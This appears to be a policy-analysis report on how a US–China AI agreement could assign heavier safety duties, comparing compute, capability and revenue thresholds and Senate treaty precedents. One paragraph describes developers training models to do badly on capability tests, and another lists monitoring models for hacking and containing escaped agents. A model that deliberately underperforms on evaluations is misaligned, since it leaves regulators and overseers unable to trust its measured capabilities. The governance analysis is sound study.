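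In September Sun and his colleague Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, gave more practical advice in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). Sun wanted the two governments to name the departments responsible, agree on which incidents require notification, and arrange regular meetings of officials and technical experts. Zhou wanted clear conditions for contacting the other side in a crisis and, "if possible", common rules.

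China Daily is a state newspaper and chose which of their remarks to print, so the article is evidence that these terms were compatible with the official line on the day Trump and Xi were due to discuss AI. All the terms apply equally to both countries. In these two pieces, neither scholar asks for heavier American duties, extra time for China or an end to chip controls. Sun lists chips and export controls under competition, separately from shared dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control over agents. That is closer to how Washington divides the subject than to China's safety framework, which lists supply cut-offs as an AI risk.

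Other experts go further. Liu Chong of CICIR wants American companies to disclose more first. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a column for the Chinese business outlet Caixin, Abiri (2026) proposes that the dialogue next cover what developers must do before releasing a system. Gilad Abiri is a foreign legal scholar who teaches in China, so his view may not be representative, but Bessent also listed testing before release as a subject for the dialogue.

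The experts seem to agree on starting with definitions, contacts and incident reports, but they seem to differ on whether American companies should do more. Sun may agree with Liu but have left the point out of articles meant for foreign readers.

### Whose views are missing

The people who will negotiate for China have said almost nothing about equal obligations. Most of the quotations come from the foreign ministry, which does not run the talks. On 8 October a reporter asked its spokesperson Mao Ning when the dialogue would hold its first meeting and whether senior officials would attend. She referred the question to the "competent department", according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026).

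That department is probably the commerce ministry. Its spokesperson said in September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within their regular economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led that round. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), in a Taiwanese newspaper, added that the two sides had confirmed another dialogue for 27 November. If so, they probably did not regard the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place.

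The choice of channel may affect the terms. Officials who spend most of their time on tariffs and chips are used to trading concessions, and export controls are already part of their work. They could therefore be inclined to ask for chips in return for accepting safety duties, though the scholars at CISS do not. But He has the rank to settle a dispute between ministries, which a delegation of technical experts would lack.

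Public statements made before a negotiation can also be a poor guide to its outcome. According to Sha Zukang, Beijing changed its position on extending the NPT while the 1995 conference was under way.

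## Who belongs in the upper tier, and how parties move into it

An agreement that gives some parties heavier duties has to name those parties or set a rule for identifying them. If the rule depends on how developed a country is, China will probably claim the lighter duties. If it depends on strength in AI, China would fall in the upper tier by its own officials' descriptions of the country.

### A developing country and a leading AI power

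In May 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called China and the United States "two leading AI powers", in the ministry's official English version of his remarks (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026*, 2026). CGTN's report used "major AI powers", which was apparently the broadcaster's own translation.

Chinese officials also speak as advocates for countries that are behind. In June Guo's colleague Mao Ning said that major countries should not own AI, according to Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries, still less dominated by contest* (2026). In October Guo called for developing countries to have a stronger voice and said every country has a right to the basic capacity to develop AI independently, Xinhua reported. China can reasonably claim to be both a developing country and a leading AI power,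 since its income per person is about a sixth of the American figure while its best AI models are months behind, but it could hold only one of those positions in a two-tier treaty.

China has faced a similar choice at the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose agreements give developing countries "special and differential treatment", such as more time to meet commitments. The WTO has no legal definition of a developing country, so members declare their own status (Lenk, *China renounces special and differential treatment as a developing country*). On 23 September 2025, Premier Li Qiang announced that China would seek no new such treatment in current or future WTO negotiations.

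The next day Li Yihong, a senior diplomat at China's WTO mission, said China would keep its rights under existing agreements and remain a developing country, at the WTO and "in any other context", according to Xinhua's *China's decision not to seek new special treatment at WTO* (2025). She added that the decision did not affect China's rights in other international forums. Fortune (2025) reported that the announcement removed a point of contention with Washington. But the United States had wanted China to renounce the benefits completely, according to The Standard's *China says it won't change developing country status but will forgo benefits*.

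China's entry into the WTO in 2001 is another useful precedent. Certain farm subsidies were exempt from members' limits if they were worth no more than 5 per cent of production in developed countries, or 10 per cent in developing ones. China and the existing members settled on 8.5 per cent without agreeing on which class China belonged to.

China provides climate finance to other developing countries but does not accept an obligation to do so. The Paris Agreement obliges developed countries to help fund developing ones and encourages others to contribute voluntarily. At the Baku climate conference in November 2024, Western governments pressed for China to join the contributors. The conference set a goal of $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries in the lead. It invited developing countries to contribute voluntarily and affirmed that doing so would not change their status. Vice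 Premier Ding Xuexiang told the conference that China had provided or mobilised more than 177 billion yuan, about $24 billion, for other developing countries since 2016.

In trade and climate finance, China has done part of what others expect of a richer country while refusing to be classified as one. This suggests that it would probably accept heavier AI duties more readily if it announced them itself, or if they fell on particular companies under a rule that does not classify China. Given Li Yihong's remark about other forums, American negotiators could not cite the WTO decision as a binding precedent.

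### A list of countries

Naming the upper-tier countries in the agreement is the simplest way to assign duties, because nobody has to measure anything. The agreement could name the United States alone, or the United States and China. If it names both, they have equal duties and the other parties have lighter ones.

Companies can move, so a list also needs a rule for deciding which country a company belongs to. US export controls go by a company's headquarters and ultimate parent. Beijing seems to consider where a company was founded. AFP reported that Beijing blocked Meta from buying a China-founded company that makes an AI agent tool. Unless both governments used the same rule, a company could fall under two sets of duties or under neither.

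Lists also go out of date. The climate convention's 1992 list still leaves out China, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty still uses a 1967 cut-off to define nuclear-weapon states. A list for AI would be out of date within a year or two. If Chinese companies caught up, a list naming only the United States would leave their equally dangerous models under lighter rules, and China could refuse to amend it.

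### Training compute

Governments that regulate advanced AI by law have mostly used training compute to decide which models their rules cover. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that compute suits regulation because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to detect and count than data or algorithms.

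A developer can calculate the compute of a training run from the size of the model and the amount of data. For a language model the usual approximation is

compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a short piece of text) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. When a company does not publish these numbers, outsiders have to estimate them from its chips or from the model's test scores. Epoch AI checked its score-based estimates against models whose compute it knew, and they were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average.

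The EU AI Act requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP to assess and reduce the models' risks and report serious incidents, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish safety information about new models and report critical incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. President Biden's 2023 executive order also set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it.

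Both laws would cover far more American models than Chinese ones, although neither names a country and both apply to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU or California. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 entries, of which 26 are American and four are Chinese: ByteDance's Doubao-pro, Huawei's Pangu Ultra and two of Zhipu's GLM models. Only two entries are above 10²⁶, xAI's Grok 3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. These counts are more than a year old, and Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It did not break the projection down by country.

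Compute is also a poor guide to how the two countries compare in ability. Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute beside scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number:

| Model, 2025 | Country | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability score | Over the EU's line? | Over California's line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 | No | No |
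| Grok 3 | United States | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 | No | No |
| Qwen3-Max | China | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 145.3 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | United States | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | United States | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 | Yes | No |

The figures for Qwen3-Max, Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, but the compute estimate for Grok 3 is nearly 90 times the one for DeepSeek-R1, and the two models scored about the same. A line at 10²⁶ FLOP would have put xAI in the upper tier and DeepSeek in the lower one, along with GPT-5, the strongest model in the table. An American negotiator would have good reason to object to compute as the only test, because Chinese companies have learned to do more with fewer chips.

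A developer can stay below a compute line on purpose. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques identified by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model after its first training, and letting the finished model compute for longer on each question. With the last technique, an ability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴. Regulators also have no independent technical way to confirm the figures developers report, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. So far, it is easier to verify the chips in a building than what a company did with them, although Sastry and colleagues write that compute is easy to verify.

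Compute thresholds also become outdated quickly. The compute used to train frontier models has been doubling about every six months. At that rate, a threshold that only the largest training run crosses today will be a sixteenth of the largest run in two years. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes, and SB 53 requires a California agency to review the state's definitions every year from 2027. A treaty would need a similar way to update its threshold, and each government would know which of its companies a new threshold would cover.

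There is also no agreed compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Only four set a compute threshold, and the level above which they would prohibit training ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The leading Chinese models in Epoch AI's table are all above the lowest of these limits and far below the highest.

### Measured capability

A treaty could instead assign duties according to what a model can do in tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, on hacking exercises. On short tasks it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, and on longer ones about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. Based on release dates, that is a gap of four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months AISI had measured for earlier open-weight models.

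Who would be in the upper tier today depends on where negotiators draw the line and what the tests measure. A line at the hacking ability American models reached a year ago would put companies from both countries in the upper tier, while a line at last month's level would probably include only American companies. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged Zhipu's GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* found in October that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, trailed closed models by six to seven months on cyber tasks. The gap between the two countries in general ability has also averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen.

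Developers could cheat by training a model to do badly on the test, or by submitting a weaker model than the one they use themselves. Honest testers can also miss an ability if they do not give the model good tools or enough time. Some developers would keep their models just below the threshold. French companies cluster at 49 employees because several labour duties start at 50, and an AI company might release a model that scores one point below the threshold.

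The choice of tester would be politically sensitive because the institutes with the most published results belong to the American and British governments. Chinese negotiators would be unlikely to let CAISI, the American institute, decide alone when a Chinese company had crossed the threshold for the upper tier. The two governments could run the same tests separately and apply the heavier duties if either found that a model had crossed it. This would put safety ahead of the developer's convenience, but it would also let one government burden the other's companies with a false result, so developers would need a way to appeal.

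Capability thresholds stay useful longer than compute thresholds because they measure the danger more directly. If a model can break into a hospital's network, it doesn't matter whether its developer used 10²⁶ FLOP or 10²⁴. As methods improve, smaller companies will also cross the capability threshold, and they should then have a duty to contain dangerous agents. For an expensive duty, such as funding research that every country can use, a treaty would need a second test of whether the company can afford it.

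### Company revenue

Revenue is a reasonable test of what a company can afford. Companies listed on a stock exchange publish audited accounts, and Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. For private companies, a treaty would depend on tax records or on estimates like those of Epoch AI, which Zhang Yaqi, in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*, reported for September 2026. The figures are annualised, meaning that they project recent sales over a full year:

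| Company | Annualised AI revenue, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 65 |
| OpenAI | 40 |
| ByteDance | 4 |
| Alibaba | 2.4 |
| Zhipu | 1.8 |
| Moonshot | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 1 |
| MiniMax | 0.8 |

On these annualised figures, all eight companies would be in the upper tier if the threshold were California's $500 million, but only the two American companies would be if it were $10 billion. A negotiator could therefore get either result by choosing a threshold that sounds neutral.

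Revenue can change faster than the law accounts for it. Zhipu's annualised revenue rose from $74 million in January 2026 to $1.6 billion by August, according to Rhodium Group figures reported in Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). If sales stay at the September rate, Zhipu will earn about $600 million in the last four months of the year. It would then pass California's revenue test from January 2027, but throughout 2026 the test would use its much smaller 2025 sales.

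A company could try to stay under a revenue threshold by splitting itself up, but SB 53 prevents this by counting the revenue of affiliates. A more serious problem is that revenue is a poor measure of the reach of open-weight models, because other companies can host them and keep the income. Zhang reports an estimate that DeepSeek receives only about 8 per cent of what customers spend on using its models. A laboratory with rich backers and no product would have no revenue, however dangerous its models were. Revenue therefore works better alongside a capability test than in place of one, and mainly for deciding who pays.

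### How soon a Chinese developer would cross the line

Suppose an agreement takes effect on 1 January 2028 and places heavier duties on an upper tier, made up of any developer whose model reaches the level of the best American model of 1 December 2027. American companies at the frontier are in the upper tier from the first day. A Chinese company four months behind them reaches that level and joins the tier on 1 April 2028, and one seven months behind joins on 1 July.

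In general, a follower that lags the frontier by *L* months enters the upper tier after *L* − *m* months, where *m* is how many months behind the frontier the negotiators set the threshold. If *m* is at least *L*, the follower starts in the upper tier.

| Chinese lag | Line one month behind the US frontier | Line three months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Crosses after 3 months | Crosses after 1 month |
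| 7 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 14 months, the widest since 2023 | 13 months | 11 months |
| 24 months, the most Anthropic thinks tighter controls could achieve | 23 months | 21 months |

At today's gaps, a fixed capability line would give the two countries different duties for about half a year at most, and the negotiations would probably take longer than that. The first US–Soviet talks on strategic arms lasted two and a half years. In that time, Chinese companies would pass any capability line set at the opening session, but a list of countries drawn up the same day would still include only the United States.

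A compute threshold could keep China in the lower tier for much longer. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in late 2025, was trained with about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 1/24 of California's threshold. If Moonshot doubled its training compute every six months, it would cross the threshold in early 2028. At the same rate, Alibaba, starting from Qwen3-Max, would cross it in about January 2027. Training compute may have grown faster than this for newer Chinese models, and the chip controls may have slowed its growth for others.

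How often the line is raised also affects which tier a company falls in. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours a compute threshold that rises over time, so that it affects only a few frontier systems. If a capability line rose every day with the American frontier, a Chinese company with a constant lag would never cross it. If officials instead reset the line each January to the American level of the month before, a company four months behind would spend the first three months of every year in the lower tier and the rest in the upper one. A company seven months behind would change tiers every six months, and no testing programme could work with companies switching this often.

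The drafters could avoid this by making upper-tier membership permanent, or by using two lines. A fixed line would suit duties that follow from a dangerous ability, such as containing agents and testing models before release. A line that moves with the frontier would suit duties that make sense only for the leader, such as sharing new test methods. With two lines, China would soon have the same safety duties as the United States, and would take on the leader's extra duties only if its companies came close to the lead.

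The parties to a treaty are states, so the text would also have to settle what happens to China when its first company crosses the threshold for the upper tier. If the whole country moved up, a start-up in Hangzhou would face the heavier duties because of a model that Alibaba built in the same city. It would be fairer to apply those duties company by company, with each government responsible for enforcing them on its own developers.

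Some companies might need a reason to move into the upper tier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that access to the newest AI chips could depend on taking part in the scheme. Chinese developers would then have a reason to accept inspection, and Beijing could present the upper tier as a right as well as a burden. Washington would have to loosen its chip controls to make this offer.

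### What would make the difference last longer

The half-year estimate depends on the gap between the United States and China staying about the same, which some Chinese developers have doubted. In January 2026, Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie warned that the gap "may actually be widening", according to The Standard's *Dazzling Chinese AI debuts mask growing pains*.

The figures on chips support him. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Huawei makes a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does, and Epoch AI estimates that this fraction could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts China's AI construction at 15 to 20 per cent of the American level, although it expects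 Chinese spending to double this year.

The tests do not show the gap widening so far. The gap AISI measured in hacking ability shrank, and Epoch AI's lag for open-weight models is only four months. Chinese models have stayed within about a year of American ones even though China has been short of chips the whole time. But these tests cover models that outsiders can use. If American companies kept their best models to themselves for longer, the real gap could grow without changing the published scores. An upper-tier threshold based on an unreleased American model would then keep Chinese companies in the lower tier for longer.

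American companies might begin to automate most of their own research, which would favor whoever has the most chips. If China's lag grew to two years, a capability threshold for the upper tier would separate the countries for nearly as long, and the terms of the lower tier would matter much more to both governments. If Chinese companies took the lead, the same threshold would put the heavier duties on them first, without an amendment to the agreement.

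## Whether Washington would accept unequal duties

A rule that puts heavier duties on the most advanced developers would currently apply mainly to American companies. Even if Beijing thought this fair, a US president would have to sign the agreement, and later presidents and Congresses would have to keep it. The US Senate has twice formally objected to agreements it thought favoured other countries.

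### The Jackson amendment and the Byrd–Hagel resolution

Senator Jackson's 1972 amendment, which urged the president not to accept lower limits than the Soviet Union's, passed the Senate by 56 votes to 35. It had no legal force, but negotiators could hardly ignore it because a future treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to limit each country to a combined total of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers. To reach this agreement, Brezhnev dropped his demand for compensation for American nuclear aircraft based in Europe.

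Senator Henry Jackson had asked for equal numbers, but the equal totals in SALT II did not satisfy him. He opposed the treaty partly because it let the Soviet Union keep 308 very large missiles of a type the United States did not have and was not allowed to build. He objected that this left the Soviet Union ahead despite the equal totals.

On 25 July 1997 the U.S. Senate adopted a resolution written by Senators Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. It opposed signing any climate agreement that required new emission limits of developed countries, unless the agreement also required "new specific scheduled commitments" of developing countries "within the same compliance period". The preamble, published by GovInfo, named China among the developing countries. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) lists 95 votes in favour, none against and five senators not voting.

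The resolution was not binding either. Bill Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 even though the protocol set no targets for China. The administration never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush cited the 95–0 vote when he rejected it in 2001. Biniaz points out in *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel?* that the resolution's wording also covered later climate agreements, and the Heritage Foundation used the resolution to judge the 2009 talks in *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen*.

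The Senate's power over treaties also affected one word of the Paris Agreement. In the last hours of the 2015 conference, American lawyers noticed that the text said developed countries "shall" lead with emission cuts across their whole economies. That would have created a legal duty for rich countries only, and the Obama administration would probably have needed the Senate's approval, so the conference changed the word to "should".

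However, the Byrd–Hagel resolution did not require identical duties. For example, an AI agreement covering 2028 to 2030 could require outside testing of American models from January 2028 and of Chinese models from January 2029. This would meet the resolution's condition on timing because both countries would have a scheduled commitment in the same period, but an agreement that left China's date open would not meet it.

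In September 2022 the Senate voted 69 to 27 to approve the Kigali Amendment, a treaty on HFCs, although it lets China make its first cut ten years after the United States. Before that vote, senators voted 96 to 0 to declare that China was not a developing country and to have the State Department seek a change in its status. They were evidently more united against calling China a developing country than against giving it later dates. American manufacturers of HFC substitutes also lobbied for the treaty. AI companies that already test their models might similarly support a duty to test, but they would be much less likely to support limits on training that started earlier for them than for China.

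The Senate approved New START by 71 to 26 even though the United States had to cut more than Russia to reach the same ceilings. Senators seem to mind an unequal burden less when a treaty's terms are the same for both countries. A rule that applied to any developer above a capability threshold would therefore have a better chance of approval than one that named the United States.

### Treaties, executive agreements and laws

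How many people in Washington have to agree depends on the form of the agreement:

| Form | Who approves it | How a later president can leave | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting | By giving the notice the treaty requires | New START |
| Agreement approved by Congress | A majority in each chamber, and usually 60 senators to end debate | By giving notice, though any law passed to carry it out stays until Congress repeals it | The 1972 missile agreement |
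| Executive agreement | The president, using powers he already has | By giving notice | The Paris Agreement |
| Political commitment | The president | At any time | The 2014 climate announcement |

Senate approval does not guarantee that the United States will stay in a treaty. In 2019 Donald Trump left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty without asking the Senate, which had approved it by 93 to 5. But a treaty needs 67 Senate votes, so a president has to win over senators from both parties, and that makes the next president less likely to want to leave. Ng reports that the Republicans lost ground in the November 2026 midterm elections, so a treaty sent to the Senate next year would need even more Democratic votes.

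Trump could avoid Congress by making the agreement a political commitment, as Obama did in 2014. He would have less freedom to accept legally binding limits on weapons, because a 1961 law requires a treaty or Congress's approval for any obligation to limit US forces or armaments in a militarily significant way. That law might well cover a binding ban on certain AI weapons, but the understanding that Bessent announced after Shenzhen does not appear to be binding.

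A president also cannot create a new duty for American companies just by promising it to Xi Jinping; he needs a law that gives him the power. Export control law gives him a good deal of it, as Anthropic found in June when a government order led it to withdraw two models. But that law was not written for safety testing, and a company could challenge a permanent testing duty based on it, so Washington would need a new statute to impose lasting duties on its own companies.

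### What Washington wants from the talks

Trump's public statements suggest that he is unlikely to accept limits that would slow American companies. On 13 September, the day after Amodei called for slower development, he told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). On 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he told the APEC leaders that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). He also said in that speech that AI had "some bad elements" that governments had to manage carefully.

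"Globalist" probably refers to international bodies more than to a deal between two presidents. The next day Bessent presented the understanding on military AI as a major achievement of the trip. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, he also said American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The administration will apparently accept a shared rule if it lets the United States keep its lead.

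Tarun Chhabra, who helped head the US delegation to Geneva in 2024 and later became Anthropic's head of national security, also gave priority to the US lead. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told senators that the main question for US policy was how to keep China behind in key technologies for as long as possible. He compared relaxing chip controls to admitting China to the World Trade Organization, which he considered a strategic mistake. On this view, American companies could publish more about AI risks than Chinese companies do, but it would make little sense for them to limit their training before Chinese companies did.

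Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, is sometimes credited with a plan for unequal limits. MacCarthy and Schonander write that he wants agreements with "some constraints" on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Such a plan would reverse leader-first duties, because China, as the follower, would accept the tighter limits.

But McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, does not propose that package. He mentions constraints on China's AI when explaining why Beijing would probably refuse them, and modest constraints on American AI when predicting what would interest Beijing if it were far behind. Writing before the May summit in Beijing, he advised Trump not to seek a safety agreement there. He wants the United States to tighten export controls first and extend its lead from what he estimates is eight months to 18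 or 24. He argues that China would then have little leverage and would be more likely to comply because superior American models would help Washington detect cheating and retaliate.

McGuire does not say what the eventual agreement should contain, but if China had little leverage, the terms would probably favour the United States. The United States could still accept some limits without losing most of its lead. If it led by 24 months and its companies worked at four-fifths of their normal speed for two years, while Chinese companies continued at full speed, the lead would shrink only to about 19 months. But a country so far ahead would have less reason to offer even that much.

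The Cold War history McGuire relies on only partly supports his argument. He credits the Cuban Missile Crisis with making the first US–Soviet arms agreements possible in 1963. The United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union at the time, so a large lead did not prevent agreement. But the two agreements, which set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests, imposed the same duties on both countries. The Soviet Union accepted limits on its missiles only in 1972, after it had caught up in launchers. China might also prefer to catch up in AI before it accepts limits.

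The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is an older precedent for giving less to the country that was behind. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, and Japan 315,000. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* cites the treaty as a warning against any binding limits on AI, because Japan withdrew in 1934 after its rivals had planned their navies around the treaty for years. The think tank, which favours free markets, supports talks and crisis channels but argues that a country could cheat on an AI treaty even more easily than on a naval one.

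The Japanese navy had resented the naval treaty's lower ratio for Japan from the start, and Japan gave notice that it would end the treaty after Britain and the United States refused its demand for equality. Cheating is a real risk, but it was not the main reason the treaty failed. The failure is therefore at least as good a reason to avoid giving a rival a lower limit as it is to worry about cheating. China would probably resent an AI agreement that gave the United States a higher limit.

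MacCarthy and Schonander think the two governments should not aim for a binding treaty "or even shared norms". Under this version of parallel action, Washington would never have to defend unequal duties in Congress, but it would also get nothing from China in return for precautions that American companies are already taking.

### Heavier duties that already exist at home

American companies have recently accepted several duties that an agreement with China could record. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes four layers of control:

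- monitoring of models during training and use, including for signs that they are hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the company's board that oversees the rest

On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim to convene the board committees by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

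The federal government also asks for early access to advanced models. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that Trump's June 2026 order set the access period at a month, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Some states go further and impose compulsory duties. Crowell & Moring mentions state laws requiring transparency plans and critical incident reports, and an Illinois law requiring safety audits.

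The strongest case that Washington could accept more duties than Beijing starts from those American companies have already agreed to. Suppose the United States listed outside audits, a month of government testing and incident reports in its own annex to an agreement, while China listed other duties. The agreement would add no delay beyond what American companies had already accepted. The president could tell Congress that he had given up nothing, and Beijing could point out that the leading country had promised more.

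The Paris Agreement is a precedent for unequal duties, because it requires only developed countries to fund developing ones. The Obama administration could accept that requirement without a new Senate vote because it continued an obligation from the 1992 climate convention, which the Senate had approved. An AI annex would have a weaker legal basis, because the White House accord is not law.

Trump may also want an agreement for his own reasons. Brundage and Werner (2025) argued in *America First Meets Safety First* that an AI deal with China could define his legacy as a peacemaker. He would probably find it easier to sign a list of American practices than rules written by an international body.

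### Promises that Washington can withdraw

Beijing could reply that the United States was offering promises it did not have to keep. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and does not appear to cover the wider industry. Trump calls the accord "morally binding", but the government could not use it to penalise a company that dismissed its auditor.

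China would also have trouble checking the testing period. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework under which the government reviews frontier models. Chinese officials had little reason to trust the rules if American groups could not read them.

State AI laws are firmer, because a company that breaks one can face penalties. But Congress can override them, and the White House proposed this in its March 2026 policy framework, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). State laws also cover foreign developers that do business in the state, so a Chinese negotiator could argue that they are not an American concession.

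Beijing has reason to be cautious about American commitments, because the Clean Power Plan, which was meant to help meet the 2014 American climate target, never took effect. CCTV has also demanded proof that rules work against American companies. A voluntary accord would not provide that proof until the companies had followed it for some time or an auditor had published a finding that a company did not like.

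A federal law would be better evidence. The FRONTIER Act, now before Congress, shares many of the accord's principles, including third-party evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring. Congress could pass it for domestic reasons, and the president could then record its duties in an agreement with China. A later Congress could repeal it, but only in public and with the votes of both chambers.

If Congress does not act, the agreement could instead protect China by letting either country suspend a listed duty, after perhaps 90 days' notice, if the other dropped one of similar weight. Duties to stop and report escaped agents would have to be exempt, since suspending them would endanger both countries. China might still regard a voluntary American annex as a small concession, but it would not have to keep its side of the exchange if Washington abandoned its own.
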